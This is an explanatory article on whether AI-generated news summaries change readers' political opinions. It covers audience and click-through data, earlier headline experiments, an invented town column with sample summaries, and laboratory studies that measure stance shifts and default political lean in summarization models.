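# How AI-Generated News Summaries Affect Readers' Political Views

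## What a news summary changes and how its effect is measured

An AI summary is a short text in which a language model restates one or more longer texts in its own words. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. In the past few years, companies have built AI summaries into browsers, search engines and phones, so many people now read a few machine-written sentences about a political event before or instead of a journalist's article.

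Researchers have begun to ask whether this changes what readers think about politics. Evidence that summaries differ from the articles behind them is easily mistaken for evidence that these differences change readers' opinions, but the two have to be shown separately.

### How a language model condenses an article, and where readers meet the result

Older summarizing programs copied sentences from an article and joined them together. A language model receives the article's text with an instruction such as "summarize this page". It then produces the summary a word or part of a word at a time, calculating which continuation is likely given the article, the instruction and the words it has already produced. The summary need not reuse the article's sentences, so both the selection of facts and the wording can change. Patterns the model learned from its training text are one reason a summary may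 contain an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the article neither makes nor implies.

Search engines and chatbots first look for relevant pages and then write one text from several of them, so an answer can go wrong before any summarizing starts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. Failures to find the right source accounted for more than 70% of the errors.

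Readers see AI news summaries in four main places. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet can summarize the page a reader has open. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) calls these browsers "editorial intermediaries" because they alter the news before anyone reads it. Search engines place summaries above their links, some phones condense several notifications into a line or two, and chatbots answer questions about the news. Readers have to ask for a summary in a browser or chatbot, but search engines show them automatically.

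### How many people read them, and how often they open the source

AI summaries reach by far the most people through search pages. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, while 13% use chatbots to get news.

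Most searches aren't about politics, though, and Google withholds summaries from some that are. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. A summary appeared on 13.7% of them and on 7.5% of those about politics. Searches worded as questions brought up a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other searches. Someone who asks why a vote is happening is therefore more likely to see a political summary than someone who types a politician's name. Trending searches probably understate everyday exposure, since half of these were about sports and most were only a few words long. In a study of ordinary browsing described below, summaries appeared on about 42% of searches.

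Chatbots have a much smaller news audience. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and only 1% of people call AI their main source. Of those who use chatbots for news, 34% ask them for summaries. The figures come from the yearly Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

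The American trend is less clear. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, while Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports 19% in July 2026. But the two surveys come from different pollsters, and Press Gazette notes that the Digital News Report shows no rise in the US or the UK.

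An article can correct a bad summary only for people who read it, so it matters how often readers open the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. On pages with a summary, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one. The median summary was 67 words long.

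Those records alone cannot show that the summaries caused the difference, because searches that bring up a summary tend to be longer and are more often questions. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, accounting for the wording of each search and each person's habits. The gap remained, and for short keyword searches the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared, but the researchers still do not claim that the summaries caused it.

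*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 US users installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews as the page loaded. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. Agarwal and Sen later revised the estimate to 39.8%.

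Google began giving site owners click figures for its AI features in December 2026. It says that half of the sites appearing in those features daily have a higher click rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found no such advantage at most of the sites checked, but acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Neither comparison measures how many visits sites lost because of the summaries.

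The only data on click-through from chatbots are self-reported. The Reuters Institute found that in 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten chatbot news users say they always or often click through.

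### One article, four summaries

A text's stance is the position it conveys for or against a party, person or policy. Framing is the choice of which facts to stress and which words to use, and it can steer readers without any false statement. A stance shift is a difference between an article and its summary, either in stance or in place on the left-to-right scale, including a shift toward neutral.

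The following newspaper column is invented, as are the town and everyone in it.

> *Keep the buses free* (opinion, Harwick Courier). Harwick made its buses free in January. By June ridership was up 12%, the transit office said on Monday, though it cautioned that a closed rail line may explain part of the rise. Councillor Dana Reeve, who wants fares back, said the scheme "has drained money from road repair". The council has not yet published the road accounts. Councillors vote on Thursday, and they should keep the buses free. The city was built around drivers, and people without cars have been disadvantaged for too long.

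Here are four summaries of it, also invented.

| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | A Courier columnist urges Harwick councillors to keep buses free in Thursday's vote. Ridership rose 12% by June, though a rail closure may explain part of that. Councillor Dana Reeve says the scheme drained money from road repair; the accounts are not yet out. |
| Drops a qualification | A Courier columnist urges Harwick councillors to keep buses free in Thursday's vote. Ridership rose 12% by June. Councillor Dana Reeve says the scheme drained money from road repair; the accounts are not yet out. |
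| Turns a claim into fact | A Courier columnist urges Harwick councillors to keep buses free in Thursday's vote, although the scheme has drained money from road repair. Ridership rose 12% by June, though a rail closure may explain part of that. |
| Neutralizes the opinion | Harwick councillors vote on Thursday on whether to keep buses free. Ridership rose 12% by June, though a rail closure may explain part of that. Councillor Dana Reeve says the scheme drained money from road repair; the accounts are not yet out. |

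Even the faithful summary can mislead a reader about the balance of opinion if the reader assumes that most of the town shares the columnist's view. The column itself can mislead readers in the same way, so the summary doesn't introduce this problem.

A reader who isn't told about the rail closure will probably credit free fares with the whole 12%, a mistake about the event that favors the scheme. Yet every sentence left in the summary is true and supported by the column, so the summary would pass the usual accuracy tests. Xu and colleagues, for instance, split Google's summaries into 98,020 single claims, checked each against the cited pages, and found that 11.0% were unsupported. Because this kind of test checks only the claims that appear in a summary, it can catch what the summary adds or distorts but not a caution it leaves out.

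A summary that states Reeve's accusation as fact also misleads readers about the event, this time in favor of the scheme's opponents. The column shows only that Reeve made the accusation, and the accounts that could settle whether it is true are not public. An accuracy test might miss the change unless it checks attribution strictly, because the words about road repair do appear in the column.

The neutralized summary describes the event accurately but leaves out the columnist's view and the fact that the text was an opinion piece. That may suit a reader who only wants to know about Thursday's vote. But the only opinion left in the summary is Reeve's, so although the summary takes no stance of its own, it presents only the side the columnist opposed. Someone who reads many columns summarized this way could also come to think that people in Harwick care less about the buses than they do.

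Researchers find stance shifts in bulk by labeling each article and its summary separately and comparing the labels. Xia and colleagues had a language model place each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right, based on its framing, tone and evaluative language. The model also marked each text as favorable, neutral or hostile toward each of the two big US parties. An article labeled "favorable" with a summary labeled "neutral" counts as a shift toward neutral. The scales are coarse, so a small change may not alter the label. A similar scale for bus fares would show the change in the neutralized Harwick summary, but the summary that only lost its qualification might well get the same label as the column.

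### From a changed text to changed opinions

Three things have to hold before anyone can say that AI summaries distort political opinion:

- the summary differs from the article in some way that matters;
- the difference moves readers;
- enough people read such summaries for the movement to count.

Comparing texts can show that summaries differ from articles, as the audit of 41,331 browser summaries discussed later does. Only an experiment on readers can show that the difference changes their views. Surveys and browsing records like those above measure how many people see the summaries. A large shift in stance may have little effect if hardly anyone uses the feature, or if millions read the summary but the shift doesn't change their views.

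In the simplest experiment on readers, researchers randomly assign people to read either the column or the neutralized summary. Suppose 200 Harwick adults read each one, and all 400 then rate free buses from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). In this invented example, the column group averages 56 and the summary group 52.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads readers' existing opinions evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences. People who choose AI summaries differ politically from those who don't. According to the Reuters Institute, 16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people use chatbots for news, compared with 10% of people overall. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the effect of the summaries with opinions people already held.

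Four points may be a lot or a little, depending on how much people vary. The effect size known as Cohen's d divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of individual answers, measured as the standard deviation. If that spread is 20 points, then

d = (56 − 52) / 20 = 0.2,

which researchers conventionally call small. Pick one person at random from each group, and the column reader will be the keener on free buses about 56 times in 100, where pure chance would give 50. Luck in the draw matters as well. With 200 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.9 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 8 points.

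The result also depends on the control group, the people who provide the point of comparison. Suppose another 200 adults read nothing and average 50. The summary raised support for free buses by 2 points compared with this group, but lowered it by 4 compared with the column readers. Both statements are correct, and a headline could use either, so it is important to check what the control group read. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the control group was the one that saw AI summaries, because Google normally shows them.

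Preregistration guards against selective reporting. A study is preregistered when its authors publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Someone who asks about twenty political topics and tests each at the usual 5% level should expect about one "significant" result even if the summaries have no effect, and could then report only that one. A public plan lets readers see which tests were left out and where a study fell short of its design. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) was registered with a planned sample of about 1,500 people, but 1,065 took part.

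The average effect across a population is the effect found in the experiment multiplied by the share of people who see the summary. Suppose one in ten Harwick adults sees the neutralized summary. Average support for free buses across the town falls by 0.4 points if they would all otherwise have read the column, but rises by 0.2 points if they would have read nothing. On search pages, they would more likely have read nothing beyond the headlines, since the people in Pew's data clicked a result on only 15% of their visits even when there was no AI summary.

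## Headline experiments before AI: what a short text does to readers

Headlines are short news summaries, and researchers were measuring their effects on readers decades before language models could write them. Andrew (2013), in *Political Journalism Represented by Headline News*, names three tasks for a headline: representing the story, signaling its importance, and selling it to readers. These tasks can conflict because the most faithful wording doesn't always attract the most readers.

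### True headlines that mislead

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a misleading headline can do harm even when people go on to read the article. The headlines stressed a minor point of the article instead of its main one, but contained nothing plainly false. Because participants also had the article, any effect had to come from how the headline changed their reading of it.

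In the first experiment, 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories. One reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term, and another described the same pattern in deaths from natural disasters. Half of the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the other half saw a misleading one, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students with the matching headline averaged 58% and those with the misleading one averaged 46%, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

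The burglary headline is true but misleading, like the Harwick summary that left out the rail closure. But the Australian students' text did include the long-term decline, and they still did worse on the quiz.

The experiment also included opinion pieces on genetically modified food and on fluoride. Each gave equal space to an expert and a layperson who disagreed, and the same text ran under opposing headlines. One headline, according to the online magazine Big Think, was "GM Foods may Pose Long-term Health Risks". These headlines did not affect what students remembered, but they did affect the conclusions students drew beyond what the text stated (inferential reasoning). A study of AI summaries that tests only what readers remember could therefore miss a change in their judgment.

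In a second experiment, on impressions of people, 47 students read made-up reports of crimes such as a financial scam. Each report had a photograph of the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph were also about one of these people, but not always the one pictured. Students generally rated victims and prosecutors more favorably than culprits. But when the headline was about the culprit, they rated the faces of victims and prosecutors more negatively than they otherwise did.

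Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the headline gives readers an interpretation before they reach the facts, and they read the facts in light of it. The second is that readers find it hard to update their memory after forming a first impression, even when the article gives them the information they need to correct it. *Breaking the News* (2015), an analysis of online headlines, traces the first explanation to work by Dooling and Lachman in 1971, which suggests that people later recall the details that fit their expectations.

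The two experiments were small and used only students at one university, so the 12-point gap in quiz scores is an imprecise estimate. A later experiment, in which 138 college students read three articles, found no difference in memory between accurate and misleading headlines. The misleading headline affected students' inferences on only one topic, stem cell research. A misleading headline can therefore influence people who read the whole article, but the effect seems to depend on the subject and on how carefully they read.

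### Campaign headlines and the stories beneath them

Geer and Kahn's *Grabbing Attention* (1993) was an early experiment on headlines in election campaigns. The Engaging News Project, a US research group, reports that past research found that headlines influence how people assess candidates. The group ran its own headline experiment with 2,057 adults in 2016.

In a more recent experiment, *Collision with Collusion*, researchers randomly assigned people to see more or fewer headlines about the scandal over Donald Trump's ties to Russia for one week. Republicans who saw more of them rated Trump's performance lower and reported stronger negative emotions toward him, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science textbooks. Democrats and independents did not change their ratings. The result shows that headlines can shift people's views against their own party's side,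 at least for a week. Many Democrats probably had little room to think worse of Trump, so the experiment doesn't establish that Republicans are easier to influence.

*Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports four preregistered online experiments in which participants browsed newspaper pages that mentioned some fictitious politicians more often than others. In a mock election afterwards, participants preferred the politicians who had been mentioned more often, unless the news about them was decidedly negative. They took frequent mentions as a sign of a candidate's vigor. Participants had no party label or record to go on, so the effect would probably be weaker for a president than for an unknown council candidate. An AI summary could therefore influence readers through its choice of whom to name, as well as through what it says about them.

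A headline that changes readers' views may not be a problem if the full story would have changed them in the same way. To examine this, Andrew compared newspaper headlines with the stories beneath them in *Media-Generated Shortcuts* (2007). The comparison is relevant to a theory called low-information rationality, which holds that voters who follow politics only loosely can still choose sensibly by relying on shortcuts, such as a candidate's party. Headlines can serve as such a shortcut only if they represent the stories reasonably well.

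Andrew's later study looked at the 2006 Canadian federal election, with a sample of 11,002 from 55 days of campaign coverage by the public broadcaster CBC and 12 commercial newsrooms. There were few differences between CBC and the commercial newsrooms, except in how far journalists' own opinions appeared in headlines. If the need to make money distorted headlines, CBC's should have matched their stories better. So profit does not seem to be the main reason why headlines and stories diverge, although a public broadcaster competes for attention too. Some of the divergence may come from shortening a long text, which an AI summary also has to do.

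*Breaking the News* labels the sentiment of headlines and of the articles below them as positive, neutral or negative, and compares the two. Positive articles had a neutral or negative headline more often than a positive one, while neutral and negative articles usually had a headline with the same label. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the headline misrepresents the article, because a long article usually contains both good and bad news and a headline has room for only one aspect. The same limitation applies to the later work of Xia and colleagues, who used essentially the same method to compare the stance of AI summaries with that of the original articles.

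### Links that people pass on unopened

Ecker's students had an article to read, but many people on social media stop at the headline. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75% of the time, people who forwarded a link had not clicked on it first. They shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme, on either side, than when it was neutral. They also did so more when the content matched their own politics, and partisans did it more than politically neutral users.

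The researchers also looked at 2,969 links to false stories. Conservatives shared more of these links, and so shared more without opening them, probably because most of the false stories came from conservative sites. Sundar and colleagues conclude that political content spreads on social media through superficial reading of headlines and blurbs, the short descriptions that appear with a link.

The 75% figure describes people who share links, a minority of those who see them, and some may have read the story elsewhere first. The data also cover only Facebook, though the researchers expect other platforms to be similar, according to Penn State. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a study of headlines that AI had reworded to reduce slant, cites similar evidence from Twitter, where research suggests that nobody ever clicked on 59% of shared links.

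When people share a link they haven't opened, their friends see the headline and appear to be getting a recommendation from someone who has read the article. If the friends don't open the link either, the headline takes the place of the article for them, much as an AI summary does on a search page.

### Persuasive effect times exposure

If most people see only the headline, the harm it does depends on how strongly it persuades and on how many people it reaches. Allen, Watts and Rand measured both in a 2024 study in *Science* on vaccine news. They used Facebook data from the first three months of the US rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, in 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they went about it:

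1. In randomized experiments, thousands of survey participants saw headlines from 130 stories about vaccines, including mainstream news and known misinformation. The researchers measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. One quality reliably predicted the effect on intentions: how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.
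3. With these results, further ratings and language-processing software, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that had been widely seen on Facebook.
4. They combined each predicted effect with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link.

The last step is the multiplication from the Harwick example, applied to thousands of texts:

total effect = effect per view × number of views.

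Facebook users saw the links 2.7 billion times. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of these views, or about 8.1 million. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1%, or about 138 million. One headline from the Chicago Tribune received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. It began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that health officials were investigating why.

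The doctor had died and there was an investigation, so the headline contained no false statement. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But the headline suggested that the vaccine was responsible, and most people who saw it on Facebook probably never opened the article.

A flagged falsehood did more harm per view than the Tribune headline, but the headline was seen far more often. It had 54.9 million views, while all of the flagged stories combined had 8.1 million. The headline therefore needed only about 15% of the average flagged story's effect per view to do as much harm as all of them combined.

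The researchers estimated that, in total, vaccine-skeptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged ones did. Each view of an unflagged story had less effect, so by the same rough arithmetic the unflagged stories must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 370 million. Watts told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that earlier research had almost entirely overlooked the danger of information that is "merely biased".

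In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical content. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 233 million US users, so the total was large even though the average effect was small.

The 3 million is the least certain of these figures because it depends on estimating what people actually do from what they say they intend to do. For nearly all the links, the researchers also predicted the effect per view from the headline rather than measuring it. Survey participants probably look at a headline more closely than people scrolling through Facebook, which would make the real effect smaller. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable because such errors affect both. Even if the skeptical stories were only a tenth as harmful as the researchers estimated, they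 would still have done more than four times as much harm as the flagged ones.

The comparison suggests that invented facts may not be the main danger of AI summaries. A true summary that leaves out a caution or slightly favors one side can reach just as many people, and the usual accuracy tests would not flag it, just as Facebook's fact-checkers did not flag the Tribune headline.

### How far this carries over to AI summaries

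Headline research applies most directly to browser summaries, because someone who asks a browser to summarize an open page may go on to read the article, as Ecker's students did. If the summary stresses a minor point, it could affect how the reader understands the article, as a headline can.

On a search page, the summary usually takes the article's place. In Pew's browsing data, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. Readers who don't click don't see the facts that might correct a bad summary, so it could affect them more than Ecker's experiments suggest, since readers in those experiments did have the facts.

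Many search users would otherwise have read only a headline, though, and a summary has more room. The median summary in Pew's data was 67 words, long enough to say that burglaries rose slightly this year after a much longer fall. A headline writer with six or seven words has to choose between those facts. A summary also doesn't need to get anyone to open the article, so there is less reason for it to hint at something the article doesn't support. A plain summary saying that the cause of the doctor's death was unknown would have been better than the Tribune's headline.

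Readers also judge a headline partly by where it comes from. A conservative who sees a headline from the liberal channel MSNBC can allow for the outlet's politics. According to Feroz and Kunst, partisans are typically less inclined to believe factual claims when the language suggests that the other side wrote them. An AI summary may drop the loaded words that would have made such a reader suspicious but keep the article's selection of facts. If it combines several articles, readers may not be able to tell which outlet supplied which claim. This could make a slanted summary more persuasive than a slanted headline, although some readers distrust anything written by AI and may discount it.

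The contrast with headlines is less sharp than it used to be, because many people already see headlines away from the outlet that wrote them. Trexler (2026) notes in *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News* that few people now get political news directly from news outlets, while many come across it through social media and aggregators. Phone alerts can mislead in the opposite way. When Apple's software condensed news notifications, its false alerts appeared under the names of real news outlets.

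Responsibility is also clearer for headlines. An editor approves one headline, everyone can see it, and the outlet can correct it after a complaint. A chatbot may word its summary differently for each person who asks, so a journalist may never see a summary that misrepresents their article.

Multiplying effect by exposure also needs some adjustment for AI summaries. Headlines come from many newsrooms with different politics, and some of their slants cancel out for a reader who sees a mixture. One company's language model may summarize articles from all of those newsrooms. If the model has a consistent lean, even a weak one, all its summaries push readers in the same direction, so exposure has to be counted across every summary a person reads. Allen and colleagues could do their calculation because they had Facebook's figures for each link. A similar estimate for AI summaries would require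 a record of each summary's text and how many people saw it, which only the companies that produce the summaries can keep.

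## Laboratory tests of whether summaries keep an article's political stance

Since 2023, computer scientists have looked for political slant in AI summaries by having language models summarize large numbers of news articles. They compare each summary with the original article or with other summaries of it. Nearly all of these tests examine only the texts, not how the summaries affect readers.

### P3SUM and the author's perspective

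Researchers had mostly graded summaries on readability and factual accuracy. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued that a good summary should also keep the author's political perspective. In their view, a summary that changes an article's stance misrepresents its author and may misinform readers. They rejected the alternative of removing bias to make every summary neutral.

To find out how often summaries change an article's stance, researchers gave 500 news articles to six summarizing systems, including ChatGPT and two older programs called T5 and BRIO. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, then labeled every article and summary as left (−1), center (0) or right (+1). The stance shift is the summary's score minus the article's, so a left-leaning article with a centrist summary has a shift of +1.

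More than half of the summaries got a different political label from their article, and about a quarter moved to the partisan extremes. Invented facts can explain few of these shifts, since ChatGPT's summaries scored 0.89 out of 1 on an automatic accuracy test. Liu and colleagues found that the systems tended to summarize only some sides of an article's argument.

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on reference summaries written by people, which developers use to train and grade summarizing systems. The stance label changed for 57% of the summaries in a CNN and Daily Mail collection, and for 61% in XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Models may learn to shift stances from such examples. When the researchers showed ChatGPT an article with a human summary that had shifted left or right, ChatGPT's own summary was more likely to shift in the same direction.

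These figures also cast doubt on the classifier. In XSUM, 38% of the human summaries moved two steps to the right, meaning the classifier labeled the article left and its summary right. BBC journalists are unlikely to have reversed the politics of more than a third of their articles in a single sentence. The classifier probably treats one sentence differently from a whole article. If so, some of the shifts in the machine summaries are also measurement errors.

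In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labeled an article about the divided country facing Joe Biden after the 2020 election as centrist. T5's summary said that a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters would limit Biden, and the classifier labeled it left-leaning. Nearly all of the summary's words come from the article, so any change in stance came from the choice of which sentence to keep. BRIO's summary said that Biden had to confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change. The classifier labeled this summary right-leaning, though few American readers would.

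P3SUM is also the name of the remedy that Liu and colleagues built. An ordinary language model writes from the first word to the last, so a classifier that tried to steer it would see only an unfinished text. P3SUM uses a diffusion model, which drafts the whole summary at once and revises it many times. The draft is a table of scores, with one score for every word in the vocabulary at every position, so a program can adjust it by small amounts. It starts as random noise, and each round of revision has four steps:

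1. The model estimates the finished summary from the current noisy draft.
2. The classifier reads this estimate and calculates how well it fits the article's original stance.
3. The program adjusts the scores in the direction that improves the fit fastest.
4. The program settles on a likely word for each position, mixes in some noise, and passes the result to the next round.

The third step follows the formula

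new draft = draft + λ∇f(y | draft),

where y is the article's stance, f is the classifier's score for that stance, ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and λ sets how hard the program steers. After 1,000 rounds, the highest-scoring words become the summary.

P3SUM kept the article's label in 54% to 55% of cases on three collections of news, compared with 49% to 54% for the best competing system on each collection. Steering raised P3SUM's success rate on one collection from 34% to 54%. But the label still changed in almost half of the summaries, even though the same classifier both steered and graded them. Simply instructing other models to preserve the stance had mixed results. It raised the success rate of a model called Falcon from 41% to 47% on one collection and lowered it slightly on another.

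### The same article with another politician's name

Another method does not require classifying a text's politics. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, all from 2020 and 2021. They replaced the politician's name throughout with another president's and had four programs summarize both versions. The two versions differ only in the name, so any other difference between the summaries must come from what the program associates with the name.

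One of the programs copied sentences from the article, and the other three wrote their own. Those three named Trump less often than Biden, Barack Obama or George W. Bush in the same article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump, and leaving it out makes a government decision look more like a personal one. Most of the programs tended to give Biden the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Outdated training text is a likely cause, because the three programs had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for much of that period.

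Zhou and Tan do not accept the interpretation that the summaries are "anti-Trump", because naming a politician less often could hurt him in a story about a popular law but help him in a story about a scandal. They also leave open how an ideal program should summarize two articles that differ only in one name. Some differences between the summaries may be reasonable, since readers might need to be told who a lesser-known politician is.

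The experiment shows that names alone can change a summary, but it gives less information about the size of the change. The paper reports the direction of each difference and whether it is statistically significant, and with more than 240,000 articles even a tiny difference can be significant. The four programs are older than ChatGPT, so these results, like the percentages in *P3SUM*, are now mainly of historical interest, though later studies still use versions of both methods.

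### The Polarization Index

In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2024), Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh tested whether models take a side without being asked. They collected 20,344 articles through Google News on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, mostly from 2022 and 2023. Four models each wrote three summaries of every article: one from a pro-Democratic angle, one from a pro-Republican angle, and a default summary, written with no political instruction.

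The researchers then measured which partisan version the default summaries resembled more. They trained one classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell default summaries from pro-Republican ones. The more alike two sets of texts are, the more mistakes a classifier makes. Its accuracy, which they write as "diff", is 1 if it is always right and about 0.5 if it does no better than a coin toss. The Polarization Index is the difference between the two accuracies:

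P = diff(Democrat, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral),

where "neutral" stands for the default summaries. Suppose the first classifier sees 1,000 summaries, half of them default and half pro-Democratic, and sorts 550 correctly. The second sees 500 default and 500 pro-Republican summaries and sorts 600 correctly. Then

P = 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05,

or −5 percentage points. The default summaries were harder to tell apart from the pro-Democratic ones, and Vijay and colleagues interpret a negative index as a bias toward Democratic views. They found the following values, in percentage points and rounded here to one decimal place.

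| Model | Abortion | Guns | Healthcare | Immigration | LGBTQ+ rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −4.3 | −5.2 | −6.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.5 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| PaLM 2 | −2.4 | −9.5 | −4.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | −1.0 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Average | −2.8 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −2.6 | −2.1 |

The average is negative on every issue and most negative on guns. Vijay and colleagues conclude that the models' default summaries lean politically even when no user asks for it, which can be called a default lean. Vicuna is an exception, as its index averages −0.04 across the five issues and is positive on two of them.

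A short version of Vijay and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of an article about hoax calls reporting school shootings in New Mexico. The default summary said the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", almost the same wording as in the pro-Democratic summary. If the article contained no such appeal, the model added a political opinion to a crime report. That would be a serious failure, but a single example can't show how common it is.

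The index itself is weaker evidence of a lean than it looks, because default summaries can be harder to tell apart from pro-Democratic ones without leaning left. Imagine a model whose default summaries are perfectly neutral. Its partisan summaries are just as neutral, except that one in five of the pro-Republican ones begins "As a Republican newspaper". A classifier can spot those and has to treat all other summaries as default. It then gets every default summary right but only a fifth of the pro-Republican ones, so its accuracy is

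0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

The other classifier has no cues to use and stays at 0.50. The index is −10 points, further from zero than any value in the table, even though the default summaries have no lean. Such giveaways do occur, as in the pro-Democratic summary of the New Mexico story, which contains the phrase "As a democrat newspaper".

The index also doesn't account for what the articles said. The words most typical of the pro-Democratic summaries on guns included "violence" and "shooting", which are hard to avoid in an accurate summary of a report on a shooting. A default summary could therefore resemble the pro-Democratic version because it reflects the article. If the articles leaned left, default summaries that kept their stance would also produce a negative index, even though they would be correct by the standard of *P3SUM*.

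The two accuracies were also close to chance. On average, the classifiers correctly distinguished default summaries from pro-Democratic ones 55% of the time and from pro-Republican ones 58% of the time. Either the models barely changed their summaries when instructed to take a side, or the classifiers were poor at detecting the changes. In both cases, the gap of a few points is little evidence of how a reader would see the default summary.

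Vijay and colleagues also looked for signs that different models share a slant, which would matter for readers who use several of them. They report a 55% overlap between models in the words most typical of pro-Democratic summaries, but this average includes each model's comparison with itself, which is always 100%. Without those comparisons, the overlap is about 41%. Classifiers trained on one model's summaries sorted another model's correctly only about 53% of the time, so there is little evidence of a common political language.

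A more direct test would be to have people from both parties rate the political stance of the articles and the default summaries without knowing how either was produced. If they rated the summaries as further left than the articles, that would show a default lean. The negative index is consistent with such a lean but doesn't prove it.

### Newer models and the political center

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The models summarized 1,000 articles, with equal numbers from the left, center and right according to AllSides, a service that rates the political lean of US news. Each model wrote four versions of every summary, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled all the summaries.

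The faithful summaries matched the article's label only about 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most of the mismatched summaries were labeled center. Even when Kennedy and colleagues asked for a partisan summary, the result was often labeled center, though rarely the opposite side. GPT-5 produced a recognizably left-leaning summary 89% of the time when asked for one, but a right-leaning one only 61% of the time. Grok 4 followed both instructions best, at 95% for left-leaning summaries and 83% for right-leaning ones.

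The researchers call this pattern "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training makes models prefer cautious, centrist language. They did not test that explanation, for example by comparing versions of a model with and without the training. They also suggest, more simply, that the faithful summaries scored low because many of the original articles didn't lean strongly.

How Gemini judges full articles matters here as well. In another part of the study, the models labeled 12,000 complete articles, and Gemini's agreement with AllSides beyond chance was 0.205 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With three equally common labels, that means it matched AllSides

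1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3 ≈ 0.47,

or 47% of the time. So Gemini disagreed with AllSides about more than half of the articles before anyone had summarized them. The summaries' 38% to 44% is only a little lower, and summarizing may account for no more than that gap. The evidence for a pull to the center is stronger in the partisan versions, because there the models had clear instructions to take a side and often produced something Gemini saw as neutral.

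This unequal response to instructions also distorts the Polarization Index. A model that is poor at writing right-leaning summaries will produce pro-Republican versions that resemble its default ones. That raises the index and makes the model look more Republican, even though its default summaries are unchanged.

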